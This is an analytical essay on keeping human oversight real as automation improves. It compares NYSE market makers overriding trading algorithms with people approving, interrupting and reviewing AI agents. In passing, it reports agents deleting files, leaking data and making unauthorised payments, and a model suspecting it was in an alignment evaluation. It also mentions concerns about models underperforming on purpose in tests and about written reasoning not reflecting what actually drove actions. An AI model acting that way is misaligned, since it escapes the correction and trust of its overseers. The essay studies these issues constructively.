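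Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt Aghion and Tirole's model by giving the superior an AI to investigate projects. The AI identifies the firm's best project with some probability, and a human employee also decides how hard to search. If the AI has the final say, the employee's search matters only when the AI finds nothing, so the employee searches less as the AI improves.

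In the simplest version, an employee working alongside an AI that succeeds half the time will also succeed half the time. Suppose the firm's favourite project is worth 100 to it and the employee's favourite is worth 80. The firm can expect 50 from the AI and another 20 from the employee, or 70 in all. Without any AI the employee would search hard enough to succeed every time, and the firm would get 80. The AI has to succeed more than three quarters of the time before the firm is better off having it. (An employee who never fails alone is a generous assumption, and a weaker one would lower that threshold.)

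Giving the employee the final say can help the firm. If the employee values the firm's favourite only half as much as their own, having the final say raises the employee's success rate from 50 to 75 percent and the firm's expected return from 70 to 72.5. Athey and colleagues find that a firm might even choose a less reliable AI than it could have, to keep its employees working. Once a nearly perfect AI is available, though, the firm does best to let the AI decide.

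Paying people to stay alert also gets more expensive as the machine improves. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, summarises work by Bastani and Cachon, who call this the human-AI contracting paradox. Suppose a careful check takes 30 cents' worth of effort and raises the chance of catching an error from zero to 60 percent. If the machine errs 5 percent of the time, the firm must offer a bonus of at least $10 for each correct result to make the check worth the worker's effort. If it errs once in 10,000 times, the bonus must be at least $5,000, and the firm would owe it for almost every item.

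Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that no payment based only on whether results are correct can avoid this. More elaborate schemes may slow the growth in pay, but pay still rises without limit. Their solution is to plant errors and pay people for finding them. If one item in 20 contains a planted error, a $10 bonus for each one caught is enough in the example, however reliable the machine is. This works only if reviewers can't tell the planted errors from real ones.

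All these models assume that people know how good the machine is. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) show that people who overrate an AI can withdraw so much effort that, over some range, a better AI makes the joint result worse. People who underrate it still benefit from improvements, but more slowly. Qi and Wang also cite a model by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which supervisors never learn whether the machine is better than they are. A DMM who takes an auction away from the algorithm has this difficulty, because nobody trades at the price the algorithm would have set.

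### Sending people only the doubtful cases

A firm can restore the value of the veto by choosing which decisions a person sees. If a machine makes 100 errors in a million decisions, and a trigger flags 1,000 cases that contain 50 of those errors, the error rate among the flagged cases is back to 5 percent.

| Who checks the million decisions | Errors caught | Good decisions stopped | Total cost of missed errors and false stops |
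|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| A person checks all of them | 60 | 19,998 | 23,998 |
| A person checks the 1,000 selected cases | 30 | 19 | 7,019 |

Seventy errors get through, including 50 that no human sees. If a person checked everything, only 40 would get through, but there would be almost 20,000 more false stops.

A much cruder trigger could still be worth using, because the cases it selects need an error rate only above one in 3,000, a little over three times the overall rate. But with a trigger that weak, nearly every veto would still be wrong, and the supervisor would hardly ever see a real error to learn from.

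Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) reached a similar design by experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. People checking facts online with an AI's predictions made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy automated cases where the AI was confident and left the uncertain ones to people. Showing people the AI's prediction as well added almost nothing. After an experiment with radiologists, Agarwal, Moehring and Rajpurkar likewise concluded in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that a case should usually go either to the person or to the AI, and rarely to a person assisted by the AI.

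The NYSE's liquidity replenishment points were triggers of this kind, and so are its limits on how far an algorithm may move an opening price. A price move is a convenient signal because software can measure it instantly, but it is crude. On 24 August 2015, the limits then in force selected about half the exchange's stocks at once, and selecting that many barely concentrates the errors.

### Where the arithmetic breaks down

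The example gives every error the same cost, but real losses vary widely. At one error in 10,000, the veto becomes worthwhile again if the average error costs more than about 333, and a few disasters can push the average that high. If 99 errors in 100 cost 100 each and the hundredth costs 100,000, the average is about 1,100 and the veto is worth roughly 0.05 per decision instead of −0.014.

This is the best argument for keeping a supervisor over a very reliable machine, but it assumes that the supervisor catches disasters as often as ordinary errors. Knight Capital's staff had 45 minutes to stop a disaster and made it worse. A firm also has too few disasters to learn from experience how often its supervisors catch them.

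Errors also come in clusters. The NYSE missed 2,824 opening auctions on 24 January 2023. That was 83 percent of the day's openings, but about one in 300 over a year. One correct veto at 9:30 would have prevented thousands of errors, so a supervisor who checks whether the whole system is working can be worth far more than one who checks individual prices. But a trigger can also fail during a cluster if it relies on the same data as the machine.

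The most awkward case is a person who is wrong on the same questions as the machine. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment that included 122 questions on which an AI had little confidence. Low confidence worked well as a trigger for human review, since the AI was wrong on 76 of them. One form of AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points on the questions the AI got right, but by only 5 points on those it got wrong, a gain that could be chance. People who saw the AI's wrong answers adopted them more often than not.

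*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) offers the explanation that people treat an AI's advice as independent evidence even when it rests on the same information as their own judgment. When the overlap is severe, an AI that surpasses the human does better alone than with the human's input, but someone who correctly allowed for the overlap would always add something. The overlap is large on the NYSE floor, where the DMM and the algorithm read the same order totals before an auction. The DMM can improve on the algorithm mainly by knowing what the totals leave out, such as news or a broker's hint about a client.

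### Managers who overrule algorithms

Researchers have tested overrides in other businesses, where errors are common enough to count. The largest tests took place at Zalando, a European online fashion retailer. An algorithm sets its discounts. Managers can replace them with bigger ones, and did so for about 7 percent of prices. The managers knew about fashion trends that the algorithm couldn't detect, but they always proposed the same discount for every country, while the algorithm could adjust to each market.

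For 15 days, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, blocked a random selection of the managers' price overrides that a forecast had ranked in the bottom half. This raised profit on those products by 237 percent, a figure that is so large partly because the managers' prices would have lost money in half of the sample. A second experiment blocked overrides of every quality in eight countries and had no significant effect on profit overall, although blocking the better half of the overrides reduced profit.

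Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando, and two weeks may be too short to measure the cost of clothes left unsold at the end of a season. Still, random assignment makes this much better evidence than anything from the NYSE floor.

Huelden and colleagues recommend blocking the overrides that the forecast ranks low and keeping the rest. That would probably raise profits, and managers could still contribute their knowledge of fashion. But they could no longer protect the company from a mistake that the forecast also makes, because any override it ranked low would be blocked.

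Overrides by managers at a car-parts retailer also reduced profits overall, according to *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020). The managers beat the software on products whose sales were still growing but did worse on mature and declining ones. New products have little sales history for software to learn from, which may explain the managers' advantage on growing ones.

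American bail judges see an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release a defendant before trial, along with details the algorithm doesn't use, such as the defendant's mental health. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90 percent of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of them chose no better than at random. The judges plainly had real authority, since they overrode 12 percent of recommendations to release and 54 percent of recommendations to detain, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

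Forecasts of fashion sales and of defendants' behaviour go wrong far more often than once in 10,000, so by the formula a veto used mostly on errors should have been easily worthwhile. Many of these people could not tell the machine's errors from its good decisions. For a supervisor who vetoes at random, *s* equals *f*, and the veto in the earlier example stops being worth having when the machine's error rate falls to about one in 100, instead of one in 3,000.

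### Who pays the supervisor

The formula so far has included costs to everyone, but a supervisor's employer counts only its own. If the firm in the example bears a tenth of the loss from an error but the full cost of a false stop, its break-even is one error in 300 rather than one in 3,000. Between those rates, the public gains from the veto, but the firm would be better off without it.

At the NYSE, the employers are now automated trading firms. In January 2016 GTS bought Barclays' DMM business. Later that year Citadel Securities bought the DMM business of a rival, KCG, which made it responsible for about 1,500 securities, according to Markets Media's *Citadel Securities to Become #1 Designated Market Maker on NYSE* (2016). Those two firms and a Dutch firm, IMC, then controlled roughly 90 percent of listings, according to WatersTechnology's *Citadel Securities Becomes NYSE's Largest DMM,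 Acquires KCG's Business*. Today NYSE names three DMM firms, Citadel Securities, Virtu and GTS, and assigns one to each security. Citadel Securities' *Designated Market Maker* puts the firm's share at about 62 percent of the exchange's listings.

A DMM who overrides an algorithm is therefore usually overruling the employer's own product. Doing so may also make the firm's results look worse, because a person who stops to think about an opening price lowers the share of stocks trading within three seconds of 9:30. Citadel Securities reached 89 percent on that measure in May 2016, up from KCG's 80 percent in April, according to exchange data reported by Markets Media.

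The exchange pays the DMM firms too. Beunza and Millo report that its 2008 redesign included subsidies to help them survive. The firms now earn a rebate on each share traded against their quotes, at rates that depend on how much they quote and how much of the exchange's liquidity they supply. The SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2026) sets the rebate for a newly listed stock at $0.0035 a share in its first month. An algorithm can earn all of this money, and a DMM gets none of it for stopping a bad auction or for time when a stock isn't trading.

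With one DMM per stock, a firm can also keep the rebate and quote no better than anyone else. Bellia, Pelizzon and colleagues (2024), in *Market Liquidity and Competition Among Designated Market Makers*, studied a June 2013 reform in Paris that raised the number of DMMs per stock to eight, from between five and seven. Effective spreads fell by about 5 percent relative to those of German stocks. The reform also changed the rebates and obligations, but Bellia and colleagues attribute around nine tenths of the improvement to competition. More competition would probably improve quotes in New York too, but it wouldn't reward anyone for a veto. With eight DMMs per stock, one who hesitated would lose business to the other seven.

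The exchange is in a weak position to demand more. It handles less than 12 percent of American share trading, and the floor had become a small part of its business even before the 2008 redesign. Specialists used to earn much of their income from the exchange's auctions, but the three firms it now relies on have large businesses elsewhere. If the biggest left, most of the exchange's listings would have no DMM. Citadel Securities tells clients that, within the regulations, it commits or withholds capital "at its sole discretion".

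DMM firms have some reasons to intervene. They often trade in the auctions they run, so a bad price can cost them money. Companies going public choose their DMM, and they may avoid a firm that let a rival's shares open at an absurd price. But a company is more likely to complain about a price that is too low than one that is too high, and the investors who overpay have no say in which DMM is chosen.

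Some specialists of 2003 profited by intervening when they shouldn't have, but their successors are more likely to gain by doing nothing. When an algorithm sets a poor price and nobody objects, the firm keeps its rebate, the exchange keeps its fees, and investors bear the loss. Those investors may never learn that someone could have prevented it.

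## How people now supervise AI systems, and how far the comparison holds

The closest counterpart today to the DMM's algorithm is the AI agent, an AI system that can run commands, edit files and send messages as well as answer questions. One instruction may set off dozens of steps. Most figures on how people supervise agents come from software development, because programmers were the first to use agents on a large scale.

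People supervise AI in four main ways, each of which resembles a power that somebody held at an exchange or a trading firm.

| What the supervisor does | Nearest power in the exchange record |
|---|---|
| Approves each action before the agent takes it | A floor official approving a trade far from the last price |
| Watches the agent and interrupts it | A trader with a kill switch |
| Reviews finished work | An official cancelling trades afterwards |
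| Signs off a new model for release | A chief executive certifying the firm's controls |

### Approving and interrupting

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, by default asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accept 93 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Users could reach that rate by studying every request from an agent that is right 93 percent of the time, or by refusing seven requests in a hundred at random.

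Many users stop approving actions one at a time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while people with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for beginners. (A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the moment the agent stops.)

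Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, in which experienced users stop checking every step and intervene when something goes wrong. The news site The Decoder was less impressed and wrote that they "don't intervene much more often". Longer turns could account for the whole increase in interruptions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reported that a novice's prompt set off about five actions and an expert's about 12. Interrupting 5 percent of five-action turns means one interruption per 100 actions, while interrupting 9 percent of 12-action turns means one per 133. This check is rough because one study measured experience with the tool and the other knowledge of the subject.

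The reasons for interrupting are better evidence of authority. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32 percent supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The people who made corrections changed outcomes, much as the Citigroup trader did, probably because they too knew what the result should look like.

On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more often than people interrupted it. These questions send doubtful cases to a person, as the NYSE's price limits did. But the exchange set those limits, while the agent itself chooses when to ask, so it will not ask when it is confidently wrong.

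Human involvement also falls as the work gets harder. For agents built by Anthropic's customers, 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 percent on highly complex ones. The NYSE did the opposite, giving ordinary openings to algorithms and difficult ones to people. Anthropic's explanation is that approving each step becomes impractical when a task has many steps. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that networks of agents may leave even fewer opportunities for direct oversight.

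People keep more control over the purpose of the work than over how it is done. Across about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished, but only 20 percent of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15 percent of those led by experts in the subject ended in a success that Anthropic could verify, compared with 4 percent of those led by novices. Claude graded both the users' expertise and the outcomes from transcripts, so the numbers are approximate.

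### Reviewing finished work

AI now generates 75 percent of new code at Google, and human developers review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. The share was 25 percent in October 2024. The number of changes people review does not show how many they reject, and the volume makes careful review harder.

Epoch AI, a research group, examined the work of 41 main contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It had AI models estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8 percent of contributors' working days contained changes estimated at more than 24 hours of work in total, up from 2 percent a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved. If careful review takes a quarter as long as writing the code by hand, 24 hours' worth of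 changes would still take six hours to review.

The AI laboratory Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88 percent of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and that it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, has since called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

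The 88 percent suggests that AI could not do most of the work alone, but it doesn't show that people controlled how the work turned out. Steering could mean throwing out a design, or typing one sentence and accepting whatever came back. The need for human labour also doesn't guarantee people authority. The NYSE needed its clerks before the Hybrid Market, and managers took the amount of work the clerks did as a reason to automate. The share of changes that people rejected or substantially altered would be a better measure of authority, especially if someone also checked whether the rejected changes were bad.

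### Signing off a release

Reviewing a model before release is in principle the strongest of the four powers, because the company can take its time and customers do not yet depend on the model. For example, the review in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers the risk that people will misuse the model for weapons or cyberattacks, safety tests by outside organisations, and whether the model recognises tests or deliberately underperforms in them.

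Outsiders see less of the evidence. METR, an independent evaluator, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It writes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment of evidence they can't examine.

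AI companies do not seem to publish how many releases their reviewers have delayed or refused. Without that record, it is hard to tell whether reviewers can stop a release or whether their approval is a formality. A sign-off alone does not show that controls work, since Knight Capital's chief executive signed off the firm's controls five months before they failed.

### Whether supervising wears out the supervisor

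In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that the present way of supervising agents undermines itself. They summarize this as "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument has four steps, and the evidence for the early ones is much better than for the later ones.

The argument assumes that agents need supervision while they work. Nobody can list in advance everything a flexible agent might do, and people who check only its output miss some errors. Mitchell and colleagues cite agents that have deleted files, leaked private data and made unauthorised payments. The best reply is that people can often correct mistakes afterwards, since Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of agents' actions were irreversible. But Claude made those estimates with limited knowledge of what happened next, and 0.8 percent of the nearly one million actions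 sampled is still about 8,000.

The second premise is that people can't do the supervising that companies ask of them. A user has to work on a task, grant permissions, follow a fast stream of actions and foresee their consequences, all at once. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests.

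Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with people who say better explanations and logs will solve this, but point out that users rarely study explanations closely and may trust a system too much because it offers them. Anthropic's data suggest a better answer, which is that supervisors don't need to follow everything as long as they can step in when it matters. The data show that people do step in, but not how many serious errors they failed to notice.

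Mitchell and colleagues also claim that supervisors lose the skills they need. They rely partly on the Polish colonoscopy study, whose result a Norwegian trial did not reproduce, and they cite a study that recorded weaker brain connectivity in people writing essays with AI. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, consider the essay study suggestive at most, because it had only 54 participants and critics have published objections to its analysis. They point to contrary evidence from older technology. Across 57 studies of more than 400,000 older adults, people who used technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment, and classroom studies found that calculators improved students' skills.

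Mitchell and colleagues reply that agents differ from earlier tools. A search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise. That is a good reason to think supervising an agent is harder than using a search engine, but it isn't evidence that people get worse at supervising agents over time.

In the last step, poor supervision makes the agent harder to supervise. Companies use people's approvals to train and evaluate their systems. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training may produce more output like that. Evidence that users prefer and trust AI models that flatter them supports parts of this loop, but Mitchell and colleagues present the complete loop only as a possibility. They also note that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other AI systems. They see this as a further loss of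 human correction, though it should also weaken the loop, because training would depend less on tired users' approvals.

The first two steps are enough to support the practical conclusion that companies should design agents around what supervisors can do. The claim that supervising damages the supervisor depends on the third step, which remains unsettled.

Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that oversight will be unnecessary once AI is well aligned, meaning that it reliably does what people intend. They answer that nobody has demonstrated such AI and that perfect agents are unrealistic. But a veto can lose its value long before the machine is perfect. The objection is therefore stronger than they allow when errors do little harm, though it is weak when a single error could be a disaster.

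### What the law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, a law passed in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help employers choose whom to hire. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe its purpose as reducing the risks that technical safeguards can't remove. The company that supplies a system must design it so that overseers can understand its abilities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it. Overseers should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

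These requirements cover much of the test for real authority. But Article 14 sets no time limit like the five-second limit for alerts in the EU's rules for trading algorithms, and it doesn't require evidence that overseers have ever changed an outcome.

The Act originally set these duties to begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. On that timetable, Article 14 will have no track record for at least another year.

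Under older policies, the human supervisor is only nominal. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and concluded that most people cannot perform the oversight these policies expect. Green also argued that the policies gave governments cover to use flawed algorithms, because the presence of a human made the algorithms look safe. Gaube and colleagues similarly warn of an "illusion of human control", in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do it.

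Later research mostly supports Green's first conclusion. The bail judges who overruled an algorithm, and usually did worse than it, are an especially close test because they oversaw a government algorithm and had full power to reject its advice. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments in a 2024 analysis and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Margondai and colleagues caution that most of those experiments used simpler systems than today's and that their results varied enormously. None of this research tests Green's second conclusion, about cover for bad algorithms, which depends on how governments behave.

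### The positions of late 2026

Governments and AI companies now say publicly that humans should stay in charge. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in a UK Prime Minister's Office statement titled *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek agreement on human oversight, incident disclosure and independent checks.

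The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

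Anthropic's position was more disputed. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) that some employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand decisions to superintelligent AI. Anthropic responded that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car.

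These statements mostly concern formal authority, which NYSE specialists kept for a time after they had lost real authority. Amodei's distinction is sensible, but machines took over the specialists' market one limited task at a time, beginning with publishing the quote. OpenAI's proposal is unusual because it would restrain the machine instead of relying on a supervisor to keep up with it. All the companies have a commercial interest in appearing safe, and none of these statements has yet been tested by a case in which a company had to hold back a profitable system.

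### Where AI work differs from trading

Exchanges publish their prices, so anyone could see that something was wrong when Accenture sold for a penny. AI companies can keep their most important evidence private, as Anthropic did with METR's, which makes it harder for regulators and other outsiders to keep authority. It may be easier for people inside a company, because an agent often leaves a record of its steps and a written account of its reasoning. They can learn far more from these than a DMM can learn from a price. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that the written reasoning may not reflect what drove the agent's actions.

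Trading is also a narrow task, so a firm can turn its supervisors' judgment into a limit. Software could have stopped Knight at $2 million without diagnosing what had gone wrong. Legal arguments and research plans have no equivalent of a price band, so control over the details of open-ended work is harder to keep. But open-ended work has to start with someone choosing what to do, and users still make most of those choices. Specialists had no comparable choice, because their job was always to run the market in their assigned stocks.

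Supervisors of AI systems have more time to act than a specialist did in 2007, who had less than a second. Half of Claude Code's turns last longer than about 45 seconds, and by early January 2026 the longest one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. The extra time makes it easier to step in, provided the supervisor knows there is a problem. Trading losses show up within minutes, but a flaw in AI-written software may do no harm for years, like the Power Peg code that Knight left on its servers. Authority is harder to keep when a problem is discovered late, because the decision that mattered is long past.

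Much AI work is easier to undo than a trade. Cancelling a trade takes something away from the person on the other side, but restoring an earlier version of a file usually hurts nobody. A person who reviews ordinary AI work afterwards can therefore keep more authority than an exchange official could. But some AI actions, such as publishing someone's medical records, are harder to undo than any trade. People keep authority over those actions only by approving them beforehand, and people who accept nearly every request may give that approval without thinking.

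AI work is also harder to grade than a price. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists and found that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. They also reported a larger backlog of untested hypotheses and a substantial demand for checking AI output. Zalando could block a manager's discount and measure the effect on profit within 15 days, but a scientist who rejects an AI's hypothesis may never learn whether it was right. Under these conditions, supervisors may keep formal authority more easily, since nobody can prove that their vetoes do harm, but real authority is harder to keep because they get little feedback to help them improve.

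A conventional trading algorithm follows the same rules in a test as in the market, but an advanced AI model may recognise the test. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that in 96 percent of cases, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model can consider this without behaving differently, but reviewers then have trouble knowing how it would behave if it believed the situation was real. This makes human authority harder to keep, especially over releases, because the person who signs off a model may have enough time, skill and freedom to refuse, yet still have seen only how it behaves when it suspects a test.

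## What an oversight role needs in order to last

The European Union has adopted the delay to its human oversight rules. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), they will apply to most high-risk AI systems from 2 December 2027, so companies have about another year to design the job. The law requires them to appoint competent people with enough authority, but Gan and Gan (2026) point out in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that it doesn't specify how those people stay competent once AI does the routine work. The exchanges' experience suggests seven conditions for the job to last.

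### Triggers fixed in advance

The NYSE lets an algorithm open trading in a stock unless the price has moved past a set limit, in which case a designated market maker (DMM) has to do it. A company could likewise let a coding agent make most changes alone but send a person any change that touches payments or deletes customer data. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, similarly includes in its checklist preset thresholds that interrupt the system or call in a human.

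Someone has to keep the triggers up to date, and if they fail to cover a dangerous change, no person sees it. Reviewing a small random sample of the changes that set off no trigger would reveal some of the gaps in coverage.

Triggers can also go off all at once, as they did on 24 August 2015, when DMMs had to open about half the exchange's stocks by hand. Suppose ten reviewers each work eight hours a day and need 40 minutes to study a change. Together they can review 120 changes a day, twice the usual 60. If a faulty update sends them 900 in one day, they have about five minutes for each.

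### A machine that waits

Knight Capital's router went on trading for 45 minutes while staff looked for the fault. If a machine stops until somebody decides what to do, people can investigate before it does anything more. European rules already require a trading algorithm to stop in this way when it has repeated a strategy too many times. If the same rule applied in the example, reviewers would study 120 of the 900 changes that day, and the other 780 would wait.

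Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose a stop of this kind for AI laboratories in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research or software and question the people responsible, who would have to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, the laboratory would have to hold back every release that depended on the work until they could. The same would apply if the questioning didn't take place in time, so a team would gain nothing by stalling. To have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure, auditors would need 17 random audits if a quarter of all projects would fail, and 90 if one in 20 would. No laboratory has tried the scheme yet.

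Waiting for review delays work, and stopping is sometimes dangerous. An agent that halts halfway through moving a hospital's records could leave doctors without a complete set, so the safe default there may be to return to the old system. A long queue is a harder problem, because it puts pressure on reviewers to approve whatever is in it. If a company judges them by how fast they clear the queue, they lose the time that the stop gave them.

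### Regular work without the machine

Designated market makers (DMMs) ran far fewer auctions by hand in autumn 2020 than they had that February. Gan and Gan's model shows why even a careful organisation might let such practice decline.

In the model, staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker that sometimes breaks down. Their skill fades by 15 percent per period unless practice or training replaces it, and both cost money. The organisation maintains the amount of skill that minimises the combined cost of upkeep and missed errors. Skilled staff add less when the checker is better, so the organisation pays for less skill.

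If staff wrongly reject 5 percent of good work, the share of errors they catch is

Φ(√(0.25 + *K* + *C*) − 1.645).

Here 0.25 stands for what an untrained person would notice, *K* for the staff's skill and *C* for the checker's contribution. Φ turns the result into a probability, using the standard bell curve. The organisation with the best checker has *C* = 16 and keeps *K* at only 0.48. Its staff catch 99.3 percent of errors while the checker works, and 21.5 percent when it fails and *C* drops to zero.

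| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

Gan and Gan chose these numbers for illustration and did not estimate them from real organisations. The organisation with the best checker is also acting reasonably, because over a long period that includes breakdowns it misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15.0 percent for the organisation with the weakest checker. But a lower average is little help if a breakdown coincides with a dangerous error, or if an attacker waits for a breakdown.

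A regulator could therefore set a minimum level of staff skill. Li Gan's companion working paper, *Procuring AI oversight: External checkers and human verification capital* (2026), develops the version of the model in which the organisation makes this choice again every period, and calculates the cost of such a rule. If staff must always have enough skill to catch half of all errors when the checker fails, costs don't rise with the two weaker checkers and rise by about 15 percent with the best one.

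Training people after the breakdown would be too late. If new training takes four periods to have any effect and staff lose 10 percent of their skill each period, they must start with about 1.37 times (1/0.9³) the skill they need. They can start with less if the organisation can suspend the work or accept more false alarms. With the best checker, letting staff reject 20 percent of good work instead of 5 percent would raise the share of errors they catch at the start of a breakdown from 21.5 to 50.6 percent.

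Gan and Gan suggest borrowing from American rules for nuclear reactor operators, who must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter and pass a test every year. An operator who works too few shifts has to do 40 hours under supervision before returning. Reviewers of AI could likewise have to do a minimum amount of unaided checking.

Unaided work is slow, and where the machine is better, customers get a worse result. A company can avoid harming customers by having reviewers judge some cases before they see the machine's answer, but this may not prepare them for when the machine fails. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI that became less and less reliable. In the last stage, when the AI was always wrong, physicians who had to form their own opinion first were right 52 percent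 of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the AI's answer first. The trial tested one skill in a laboratory and didn't test whether months of practice preserve it.

### Information the operator cannot withhold

The London Metal Exchange couldn't see the large private contracts behind its nickel crisis, and now requires weekly reports of them. An overseer of AI needs the agent's logs, the code and the test results directly, because the agent or the team that wants approval could leave things out of a summary. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to engaging independent evaluators with access like an employee's. Such access increases the risk of leaks, and a company that grants it voluntarily can also withdraw it.

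But more information may not help. The Citigroup trader had 711 warnings and overlooked the important one. In the heart-sound trial, when researchers asked physicians directly, only 37.5 percent said the AI had got worse. Overseers should be able to get any information they ask for, but their usual screen should show only a few things.

### Pay that does not depend on output

A designated market maker's firm earns a rebate when its quotes trade and nothing for stopping a bad auction. A reviewer whose bonus depends on an AI model's launch date has a similar conflict of interest. That reviewer should work for a part of the company that gains nothing from the launch. Outside auditors have a conflict from the moment the developer chooses them. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* therefore proposes compulsory liability insurance, so that the insurer judging the risk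 loses money if it underestimates it. This works only for losses the insurer could pay, which may exclude the worst disasters.

Independent reviewers cost more and know less about the product. They may also become too cautious, since a person who gains nothing from a release has little reason to approve one. A company could counter this by rewarding reviewers for the good changes they approve as well as the faults they stop.

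### Protection for a veto that proves wrong

A sensible veto will often turn out to have been unnecessary. If delaying a release for a day costs $200,000 and a serious fault would cost $20 million, a reviewer who is right once in 100 vetoes breaks even. If the company penalises the reviewer for the other 99, the reviewer will soon stop objecting. Some trading firms also discourage intervention, teaching staff to regard interfering with an algorithm as a failure of discipline.

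The company could promise not to penalize anyone for a veto if they recorded a reason for it at the time. Bodkin and colleagues include a similar protection in their audits, where a poor result must not lead to discipline or a worse performance review.

A company that promises to protect reviewers' decisions has to pay for needless delays, and it may also be protecting poor judgment. Most of the bail judges who overrode an algorithm did worse than the algorithm, and such a promise would have covered them too. It makes sense to protect each decision but judge the reviewer on a long record, and to respond to a bad record by changing the job.

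### A log of overrides and their results

Outsiders can't tell whether designated market makers improve the auctions they run by hand, because nobody publishes the price the algorithm would have set. A useful log would record the machine's proposal, the person's decision and reason, how long the decision took, and what happened afterwards. It should include approvals, because those contain the machine errors that the person missed.

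*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends tracking most of these things, but warns that a high correction rate doesn't prove that oversight is good. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-written course materials at a university, suggests logging the checking time and number of changes for each item, so that a decline in checking shows up before students receive the material. It also recommends counting the checking as part of staff workloads, so that the log doesn't become another unpaid task.

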